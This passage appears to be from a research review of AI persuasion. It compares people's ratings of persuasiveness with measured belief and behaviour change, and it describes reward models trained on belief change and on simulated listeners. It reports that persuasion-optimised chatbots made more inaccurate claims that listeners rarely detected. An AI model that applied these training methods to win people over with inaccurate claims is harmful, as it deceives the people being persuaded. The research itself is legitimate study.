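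This is a problem for persuasion if a confident tone raises ratings more than it changes readers' beliefs. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that it can affect beliefs too, since a crowd worker who misses an error presumably believes the false statement. The rating and the belief may change together, as in the QuALITY experiment.

### Fluency

None of these experiments adequately tests whether preference training rewards fluency. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark spelling and grammar mistakes, but the models made so few that the researchers could not detect any effect on quality ratings and dropped the category from their later experiments.

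The closest evidence concerns complex language rather than fluency itself. Replies that crowd workers judged more complex got higher quality ratings (a correlation of .53), but the workers did not report significantly fewer factual errors in them. In Wen and colleagues' study, the arguments on QuALITY became more coherent during training, while the programs on APPS became harder to read. Coherence could be part of fluency, but nobody varied it separately from the evidence or the choice of answer. A proper test would train models on ratings of texts that make the same claims but differ in fluency.

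Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalize text that resembles the writing of particular language models. This suggests that some stylistic preferences remain, though similarity to a particular model's style is not a measure of fluency either.

### When a correction moves the bias

Fein and colleagues propose a way to remove a bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, h. They average these lists for hedged and for direct answers, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from every text before the model scores it:

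corrected h = h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the text lies along the direction. This reduced the biases for length and confidence without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test. It worked less well for model-specific styles and for flattery, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

But a correction that works on a fixed set of texts can fail once a language model trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every token. Its replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The replies may have become more confident because cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten them.

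In the same experiment, confidence did not rise when there was no length penalty, which is some evidence that RLHF does not always make models more confident. However, the starting model was already a finished chatbot, so earlier training may have raised its confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of texts cannot show whether a correction removes a bias or instead shifts it to another feature or makes the replies worse. This holds even if researchers know the true quality of every text in the set, because training can lead the model to write texts unlike those in the set. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias.

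They recommend testing each correction on the replies it produces, through training or best-of-k selection, with at least two starting models. Researchers should measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness together. For a persuasive model, they would also need to measure whether the corrected replies still change people's beliefs.

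## AI-written messages scored on both measures

Dönmez and Falenska note that much of the research on AI persuasion uses people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems. Other studies measure the effect of messages on attitudes or behaviour, and a few do both.

### Policy messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can come to view a message more favourably without changing their attitudes. The researchers therefore asked 4,829 Americans about their support for a policy before and after reading a message, and did not ask how persuasive it was. In two of the three experiments, participants read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, a message by a layperson, an AI message that another person had selected, or a text on an unrelated subject.

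| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +3.62 | +1.81 |
| AI, selected by a person | +5.04 | +2.35 |
| Human | +3.36 | +2.35 |

The numbers are gains in support, in points out of 100, compared with the unrelated text. In the third experiment, which covered four other policies, AI messages raised support by 3.15 points. The effects of the AI and human messages did not differ significantly in either experiment that compared them.

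Participants rated the AI messages' authors as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human authors, although about 94% of those who read an unselected AI message thought a human had written it. Ratings of how assertive, warm and creative the authors were did not differ significantly. The AI messages were also longer, averaging 237 words against 200 for the human messages. A panel scoring texts for logic and knowledge would probably have preferred the AI messages, even though the human ones changed attitudes about as much.

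The selected messages come closer to a test of rated persuasiveness. In the smoking experiment, 300 people who already supported the ban each read five AI messages and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade someone else. This is best-of-k selection with a person instead of a reward model. Across both experiments, selected messages raised support by 0.94 points more than unselected ones (95% interval −0.01 to 1.88).

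That could be a good result or a poor one, depending on how much the messages differed. If their true effects follow a bell curve,

expected gain from picking one of five = 1.16 × r × standard deviation of the true effects

where r is the correlation between one person's judgements and the true effects. Suppose the standard deviation was 1.4 points, as for the 2018 political advertisements. A perfect judge would then gain 1.6 points, and a gain of 0.94 would imply an r of about .58. That would be impressive, given how badly people forecast the effects of political messages in the study by Broockman and colleagues. But the interval is compatible with anything from useless judgements to perfect ones.

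### Donation appeals

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg collected ratings and measured donations. Each participant saw six short social media posts for real cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. They also rated each post from 1 to 7 on whether it made them want to donate, was convincing, and gave a compelling reason to consider donating. The researchers averaged these three ratings.

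In the first study, which had 658 American participants, people trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. In the second, which had 642 participants, laypeople wrote them and competed for a prize for raising the most money.

| | Rating, AI | Rating, human | Share of bonus per post, AI | Share of bonus per post, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 5.09 | 4.84 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Study 2 | 4.81 | 4.46 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

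In both studies, the AI had the advantage in giving as well as in ratings, and all four differences are statistically significant. The advantage was much clearer in the ratings. The F statistic, which measures how clearly a difference stands out from noise, was about nine times as large for ratings as for giving in the first study and ten times as large in the second. Because this statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, a study would need about nine or ten times as many people to show the difference in giving as clearly as the difference in ratings.

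The two measures agreed less closely on personalization. Some posts matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some suited a very different person, and some were generic. In the second study, participants gave 13.7% of the bonus to each matched post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each mismatched one. Average ratings, which combined AI and human posts, were about 4.73 for matched posts, 4.67 for generic ones and 4.50 for mismatched ones. Both measures ranked the three types in the same order, but generic posts were rated almost as highly as matched ones and received about as much money as mismatched ones. A fundraiser who looked only at the ratings might have decided that personalization wasn't worth the effort.

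In the first study, the AI posts did better on both measures even though they were slightly shorter than the human posts (36.0 words against 38.7), so length does not explain the AI's advantage. The AI posts used longer words and were harder to read, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that complex language is linked to high ratings. Caffier and colleagues suggest that polished, grammatical writing may have helped, but they did not vary it separately.

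The design probably favoured agreement between the measures. The same people rated the posts and divided the money, so someone who had just said that a post made her want to donate may have felt some pressure to do so. Everyone saw an appeal for a charity before deciding how much to give it, so the studies can compare posts but can't show how much any post increased giving. The researchers also supplied the money, and there was very little of it.

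Across all individual responses, ratings and donations correlated at .34 in the first study and .38 in the second. These correlations reflect differences between people as well as differences between posts. Participants who were more religious, for instance, tended to rate posts higher and donate more.

### A chatbot with heart-rate data

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude movement as separate outcomes. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

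After each conversation, participants rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and again reported how much they agreed with the statement under discussion. The version with sensor data scored higher on both measures. Before participants knew about the sensors, they gave it an average rating of 3.75, compared with 2.33 for the version without. Over the whole session, the data were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards that position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without.

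The two measures diverged after the researchers told participants about the sensing. Ratings dropped by about 1.6 points, and the sensor version's advantage shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer significant. Attitudes moved about as much as before. One participant said that the chatbot made quite valid points but that their own opinion was already too strong to change.

This suggests that what people know about a message's source can affect their ratings more than it affects their beliefs. Earlier work on vaccination messages, summarised by Dönmez and Falenska, also found that people often rated AI messages as more persuasive than human ones, except when the AI messages were labelled as AI-generated. If labels affect ratings in this way, developers could get different training signals for the same text depending on what they told raters about its source.

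The evidence from Wei and colleagues is weak, though. The revelation always came at the halfway point, so fatigue or boredom could have lowered the later ratings. With only 93 usable conversations, the study could also have missed a real drop in how much attitudes changed.

The sensor data also changed the chatbot's style. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the data, compared with 92% when it did not. Reply length did not differ significantly. A more assertive style may have raised both measures, but the researchers did not test style separately.

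### Learning, attitudes and signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compares another kind of self-report with both attitudes and behaviour. It recruited 14,779 British adults for conversations with AI models. The models urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had learned on a scale from 0 to 100, which is as easy to collect as a rating of persuasiveness.

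The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three types of conversation. Average reported learning correlated at .87 with a condition's effect on support for the petition and at −.15 with its effect on signing. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlations were .85 and −.16. Participants' reports therefore ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as measured attitudes would have, but did not predict which conditions would lead more people to sign.

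Measured attitude change was also a poor predictor of the effect on signing, with correlations of .05 in the first experiment and .18 in the second. Instructing a model to rely on information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for collecting signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others.

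Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already supported it, so a message can get supporters to act without changing their minds.

These results conflict with O'Keefe's finding that the relative effectiveness of messages is similar for attitudes and behaviour. However, correlations based on 15 or eight points are very imprecise. The 95% intervals are about −.5 to .5 for the correlation of .05 and about −.6 to .8 for the correlation of .18, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

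Emotional reactions have also not reliably predicted behaviour. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents who read personalized AI-written letters about climate change reported more empathic engagement, but the letters did not consistently change their behaviour. Wei and colleagues cite two similar experiments on charitable giving, in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

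### When ratings enter a meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI persuasion with human persuasion. Of the 12 estimates, eight measure attitudes, one measures behaviour, one measures stated intentions, and two use only ratings, both from the same study of vaccination messages. The researchers used ratings only where a study had no measure closer to a change in belief or behaviour, because they suspect that ratings can overstate persuasion.

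The pooled difference was effectively zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), and it remained non-significant whichever single study Hölbling and colleagues left out. They did not test whether the difference depended on the type of outcome.

Removing both rating-based estimates would probably not change the conclusion either. If all 12 estimates had equal weight and those two averaged 0.3 in favour of AI, dropping them would move the pooled difference from 0.02 to about −0.04, which would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

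The ratings could matter more for the paper's secondary findings. When the researchers adjusted for several factors at once, AI had a larger advantage on health topics than on politics, and GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Both rating-based estimates come from GPT-3 messages about health. If ratings favour AI text more than attitude measures do, that difference could appear in the analysis as an advantage for GPT-3 models or for health topics. The analysis was already fragile because it included five factors and only 12 estimates.

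Some newer studies still rely on ratings alone. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers estimate how likely AI replies to toxic Reddit comments were to persuade the commenter to be more civil and to steer the discussion back to civility. The workers preferred some replies that drew on the conversation and the commenter's history to generic ones, but the researchers did not measure whether any commenter became more civil.

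That preference may not carry over to behaviour. Cima and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which replies adapted to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. The two studies used different replies, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

### Which data could rank individual messages

None of these studies reports a message-level correlation between ratings and effects. Wei and colleagues compare two versions of a chatbot before and after a disclosure, and every conversation is unique. Hackenburg and colleagues report correlations across conditions, each containing many different conversations. The meta-analysis compares AI with humans.

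The other two studies used fixed sets of texts and put their materials online, so other researchers could try to calculate one. If the files from the smoking experiment record every choice, they could count how often each of the 50 AI messages was chosen when it was among the five offered, then compare those counts with the changes in support among the people who read each message.

Unfortunately, each message had only about 12 readers, counting those who read it as a selected message. Judging by the published intervals, its measured effect would have a standard error of about 3 points. The highest correlation we could expect is then

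standard deviation of true effects / √(standard deviation of true effects² + standard error²)

If the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, this would be about .4, even for judgements that matched the true effects perfectly.

In the first donation study, each of the 24 generic posts had about 55 readers, but the 576 tailored posts had only about five each. The generic posts are therefore more promising, but there are only four per charity, and comparing posts for different charities would mix up how persuasive a post is with how popular its charity is.

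A study designed for this purpose would need many more readers per message, and it would need to collect ratings from one group and measure attitudes in another. With 200 readers per message, the highest expected correlation in the smoking example would rise from .4 to nearly .9. A study of 50 messages would then need 10,000 readers, plus the raters.

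## A reward model trained on belief change in 56,283 conversations

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured belief change and trained a model on it, whereas the studies of AI-written messages only measured it. They had chatbots argue about politics with British adults, fitted a reward model to the results, and tested in new conversations whether replies selected with the model were more persuasive. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the work, published in *Science*, as a joint study by the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Security Institute.

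### Asking everyone twice

The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an assigned political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box. Most then talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. These conversations could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again.

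The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. Both groups answered twice, so any effect of repeating the question cancels out.

The conversations covered 707 positions on British political issues. Ten came from opinion polls. For the rest, the researchers took topics from a pollster's website and had GPT-4o write positions, half liberal and half conservative, across 15 policy areas. This variety is useful for training because, with about 80 conversations per issue on average, the reward model has to rely more on patterns that hold across issues. A model trained on only three issues might instead learn which facts work in a debate about rail fares.

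### What the reward model predicted

The researchers made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It learned to predict from part of a conversation how persuasive the whole would be. At nine minutes each, the conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time, and each gave one noisy result from one listener.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes the reward model's target as belief change in the main text and as "a persuasive outcome" in the methods, which could also mean the final attitude. The distinction makes little difference when choosing replies. Suppose a listener starts at 40, and the model predicts that she will finish at 52 after reply A and at 49 after reply B. The predicted changes are 12 and 9, so A scores higher on either measure, because her starting attitude is the same for both replies.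 A model that predicts final attitudes could go wrong if it had to infer her starting attitude from the wording of the reply. However, its input also includes everything she has said so far, and in about half of the training conversations it included the participant's initial attitude.

Reading the earlier messages also helps the reward model account for friendly and hostile listeners getting different replies. Given the same conversation so far, GPT-4o's possible replies differ largely because of its randomly assigned instructions and random word choice. The replies are therefore close to randomly assigned, although the reward model still has to learn the right pattern from the data.

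In new conversations, the reward model chose every reply by best-of-k selection, from 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

### Choosing replies worked better than imitating them

The second experiment compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. The researchers tested each method alone, both together, and neither on two open models, the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They also tried the reward model on frontier models of the time (GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3), most of which they couldn't fine-tune.

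| Models | Method | Average effect without it, in points | Change in effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Reward model | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 | Imitating persuasive conversations | 7.3 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Frontier models | Reward model | 9.8 | +0.63 |

The reward model made the Llama models about a third more persuasive, a gain of 2.32 points. Among open models with the same general training, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so matching that gain would take roughly an 18-fold increase. The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the smaller Llama improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

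Imitation may have failed because the result of a single conversation depends heavily on the listener. People who disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for participants overall. Unless the selection fully adjusted for this, many of the "most persuasive" conversations were probably ones where the listener had further to move, and copying the chatbot's side of them would not help much. The reward model, by contrast, also learned from conversations that failed to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, however, supervised fine-tuning, which is also a form of imitation, was the only method that clearly worked.

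### Why the frontier models gained less

The researchers suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. As with the policy messages that people selected, the expected gain is proportional to how much the candidates' true effects vary, so halving that variation halves the gain. Going from 12 candidates to 20 increases the gain by only 15%, because the multiplier in the formula rises from 1.63 to 1.87.

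The gain on frontier models was −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third, which had more candidates and a partly different set of models. The extra candidates can't explain the 0.88-point difference, but chance might, since the standard error of the difference, calculated from the published p-values, is about 0.5.

Other explanations are possible. Frontier models were already more persuasive, so their typical reply may have left less room for improvement. The reward model was trained on GPT-4o's conversations, so it may have scored replies from GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 less accurately, although this should have affected the Llama models too.

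### More claims, fewer of them accurate

To learn what made some conversations more persuasive than others, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in every conversation, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's results correlated with those of two professional fact-checkers at .87 for the number of claims and .84 for their accuracy.

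With the Llama models, the reward model improved persuasion. It also raised information density, the number of claims in a conversation, by 1.15 on average, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but didn't improve persuasion.

These two results do not show that a model has to become less accurate to become more persuasive. The researchers found no significant interaction between the two methods' effects on persuasion. If the methods' effects on accuracy are also additive, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither, and its share of accurate claims would be about 2.7 points higher.

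The evidence that claims matter comes mainly from varying the instructions given to the chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than that basic instruction.

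Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at .77 (95% interval .09 to .99), and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Persuasion was also positively associated with how much participants said they had learned.

The 1.15 extra claims, however, account for only about 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.32-point gain, at 0.30 points per claim. On the frontier models in the third experiment, the reward model added 0.32 claims, which would account for 0.10 points of the 0.80-point gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something else. For example, the reward model may have given higher scores to replies that answered the listener's last message better, or to claims that were more relevant. Nobody has tested these possibilities.

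The number of claims predicts differences between strategies and models much better than it explains the reward model's effect. The researchers estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among models that companies had already trained. But telling a model to use facts may also change a conversation's length, tone or other features, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the claims.

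The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy much more than the reward model did. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. By a rough calculation, the instruction to use facts led to at least twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones.

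To see how persuasive the chatbots could be, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the chatbot, its instructions and its training. These shifted attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation. (The preprint gave 26.5 points, 22.1 claims and 29.7% instead of 26.1, 22.5 and 30.0%.)

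### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Invented evidence could be more persuasive than real evidence, because a chatbot can make up a statistic that fits its argument exactly. If so, training on belief change would directly reward making up evidence. False claims could also be a by-product of making many claims, if a model that produces 25 in nine minutes runs out of facts it can state accurately.

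The researchers tested this by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, but this difference was not significant.

I don't think we can learn much from this test, because the model barely followed the instruction. In a conversation with ten claims, a rise of 2.51 percentage points means one extra false claim for every four conversations. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, the experiment would have had almost no chance of detecting it.

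A second test used all the conditions in the three experiments and fitted a regression of this form:

average attitude change = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

Because the total is held constant, c measures the effect of replacing a true claim with a false one. A positive c would mean that false claims persuade better. c was not significantly positive in any of the studies.

This is some evidence against the idea that the chatbots persuaded people by lying. But if c is zero, a false claim changes beliefs as much as a true one, so a reward model trained on belief change would reward extra claims equally whether they were true or false.

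The signal would penalise false claims only if listeners noticed them, and a later study by several of the same researchers suggests that they mostly don't. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people after a conversation whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers correlated at only .05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Asking listeners how much they learned or how honest the chatbot seemed would therefore not fix the problem.

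### How much of the effect lasted

In the first experiment, the researchers contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. For one conversation, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and for the other, 42%. This experiment took place before the reward model existed, so we don't know whether the extra 2.32 points lasted equally well.

The 2026 study followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister a plan for this follow-up, as they had for the main experiments. They argue that politeness towards the people running the survey can't easily explain an effect lasting this long. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could have been real persuasion that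 faded, or partly a demand effect.

A reward model trained on answers given immediately after a conversation can't distinguish lasting belief change from change that fades. It would still rank replies correctly if all their effects faded by the same proportion. The evidence that they do is limited but fairly encouraging. The AI's effect faded by no larger a proportion than the human persuaders' did, even though listeners had less time to think critically about the AI's long, fast replies.

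### Debaters against a slower AI

The 2026 study was designed to compare AI with skilled human persuaders, and it also provides the best evidence so far on length. Participants had a text conversation about one of ten British policies with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI had instructions to use facts and evidence. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned bonuses for being persuasive. The AI was still much more persuasive than they were.

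The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's belief, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

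In the same round, some participants talked with an AI that had to match the debaters' original speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

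The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with both versions of the AI lasted about six and a half turns, so the restriction did not work by making people leave early.

The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The analysis measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 matters as much as going from 10 to 20. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, which again suggests that false claims also persuade people.

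If the effect of claims is logarithmic, each extra claim matters more when a chatbot makes few of them, so claims might explain more of the reward model's gain on Llama. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points when the restriction reduced its claims from 37 to 12. At the same logarithmic rate, going from 5.6 claims, the average in the 2025 study, to 6.75 would add about 0.7 points. That is twice the earlier estimate but still less than a third of the 2.32-point gain. It is probably too high, because it attributes the whole 4.2-point drop to the number of claims, and the restriction changed other things too.

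The tie between the debaters and the restricted AI is another reason to doubt that the number of claims explains everything. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made 12. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they picked better claims or used some skill that counting claims doesn't capture.

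### Is a preference for length a mistake?

Models trained for approval often learned to write longer replies, and researchers usually treat this as a bias to remove. That is harder to defend when the goal is persuasion, because in the 2026 study an AI that wrote 294 words per reply changed beliefs more than the same AI writing 55. A reward model that preferred longer replies because raters liked them would have favored the more persuasive replies in this comparison.

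When the researchers restricted the AI, people's ratings of its argument strength fell by about 11.8 points out of 100, and so did their reports of how much they had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, though people found the AI more human. Rated argument strength therefore moved in the same direction as measured belief change. But this is only one comparison, between two very different versions of the AI, which is an easier test than choosing between 12 similar replies.

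The restriction changed the number of claims and the waiting time as well as the number of words, so it doesn't show that length itself persuades people. In a statistical model that included both words and claims, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length may matter mostly because it leaves room for claims.

The term "information density" can be misleading here because it refers to claims per conversation, not per word. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, with roughly two claims per 100 words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words and was less persuasive, even though it made more than three claims per 100 words.

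A developer who removes a reward model's preference for length could therefore make the replies it chooses less persuasive, unless the correction leaves its preference for claims intact. To test whether padding helps, researchers could write 60-word and 300-word replies that make the same claims and measure how each affects beliefs and ratings. If the longer replies got higher ratings but didn't change beliefs more, that part of the preference for length would be rater bias.

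The AI in the study used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both did not reduce its advantage. Confident wording goes with higher ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't seem to be why these chatbots changed more minds. Nobody randomly assigned the wording, so it could still make some difference.

### No reward model trained on ratings

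The 2025 study shows that training on belief change can work, but not that belief change is a better signal than ratings, because the researchers did not train a reward model on ratings for comparison. Such a model might have chosen many of the same replies and produced much of the same gain, especially if participants give higher ratings to conversations with more information.

The study already contains much of what a comparison would need. Participants answered rating questions after each conversation, so the researchers could train a second reward model to predict one of those ratings from the same 56,283 conversations. They could then use each reward model to choose from the same 12 candidates, and randomly assign which choice the participant sees. Other researchers can't easily do this because the raw conversations are not public. The UK AI Security Institute also withholds most of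 the transcripts from the 2026 study, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, and the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the reward model achieved on Llama. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.53 points lower. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's approval, so training on ratings might have made GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate without anyone intending either. But OpenAI's methods are opaque, and the update could have changed many other things.

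### Choosing among similar replies

The study probably underestimates what this signal can do. All 12 or 20 candidates at a given turn came from the same instructions. If the instructions were to tell stories, for example, the reward model could pick the best story but couldn't switch to facts and evidence. The difference between those strategies was among the largest in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the instructions fixed to see what the reward model added to them, and they describe the resulting gain as a likely lower bound.

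This may also be why the reward model added so few claims and reduced accuracy so little. It could only choose replies that the chatbot might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning would change the chatbot itself and could push it much further towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If that includes making more claims, accuracy could fall by much more than 2.22 points, and the share of inaccurate claims might approach the 30% found in the study's most persuasive conversations.

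## Simulated listeners as a source of belief change

Reinforcement learning needs new conversations throughout training because each update changes what the persuader writes. A reward model fitted to old conversations can score the new replies, but the new conversations still need a listener. Several research groups use simulated listeners and also measure those listeners' beliefs.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader using belief change in simulated listeners. Each training step used 64 conversations of up to six turns, with a belief reading after every turn. Their best model took 60 steps, or 3,840 conversations and up to about 23,000 readings. By comparison, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, analysed 255 conversations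 with people, collected over just over three months.

Using people as listeners would not be prohibitively expensive. Moore and colleagues paid $2.50 per text conversation, so 3,840 conversations would cost about $9,600. The larger problem is noise. The training method has the persuader attempt each scenario four times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average of the four. Nobody can hear four versions of an argument for the first time, so each attempt would need a different person, and differences between the people could easily outweigh differences between the attempts. A simulated listener can start from the same state every time, and in principle researchers could observe the same listener with and without a message.

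### Three questions after every turn

The listener in Liu and colleagues' experiment is Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the persuader is a smaller model from the same family. The listener's prompt describes a character with a hidden reason for resisting. In one scenario, a hospital executive has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. The doctor secretly fears that a change will reopen a review of two complications, and he becomes more resistant at any hint of an administrative motive. The persuader's prompt doesn't mention his fear or what makes him more resistant.

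After each of the listener's replies, the software copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question to the copy, and records the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the listener's next word. It then discards the copy, so the question can't influence the rest of the conversation, as it might with a person, who would remember being asked.

The understanding question asks whether the persuader has understood what worries the listener. The persuasiveness question asks whether the persuader is persuasive, and the openness question asks whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. For each question,

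s = P(yes) − P(no)

which runs from −1 to +1. The listener's belief after turn t, written B(t), is the average of the three values of s, and the persuader's reward for that turn is

reward(t) = (B(t) − B(t − 1)) / 2

In one test conversation, a lab manager tried to persuade a senior scientist to replicate a result before submitting a paper. After two turns, the three values were −0.98, −1.00 and −0.96, averaging −0.98. The persuader then offered a concrete 30-day plan, and the values became +0.99, −0.64 and +1.00, averaging 0.45. The reward for that turn was (0.45 + 0.98) / 2, or about 0.72. Such jumps are common because the listener is usually almost certain of its answer, with s above 0.95 or below −0.95 in 83% of readings.

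Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to half the difference between the listener's final and starting beliefs. The persuader therefore can't increase its total reward by dragging out the conversation, or by lowering the listener's belief and then raising it again.

### A rating inside the belief measure

The persuasiveness question is "Is the persuader persuasive, e.g., using effective and suitable persuasion strategies?", so a third of this belief measure is rated persuasiveness. The understanding question also has the listener judge the persuader, and the openness question has the listener report a change. None of the questions asks whether the listener agrees with the proposal.

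Including the persuasiveness rating can change which turn gets the credit. In the lab conversation, the listener's answer to the persuasiveness question became positive only after the fourth turn, when the persuader handed the decision back to the scientist. That turn earned 0.24, all from the rating. If only the other two questions were used, the third turn would have earned about 0.98 instead of 0.72, and the fourth about −0.02.

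Over longer stretches the distinction matters less. The levels of the three answers correlated at .85 to .95, so a listener who found the persuader persuasive nearly always also reported being more open. Changes from one turn to the next were less closely related. Changes in persuasiveness correlated at .56 with changes in openness and at .14 with changes in feeling understood.

### Acceptance under each reward

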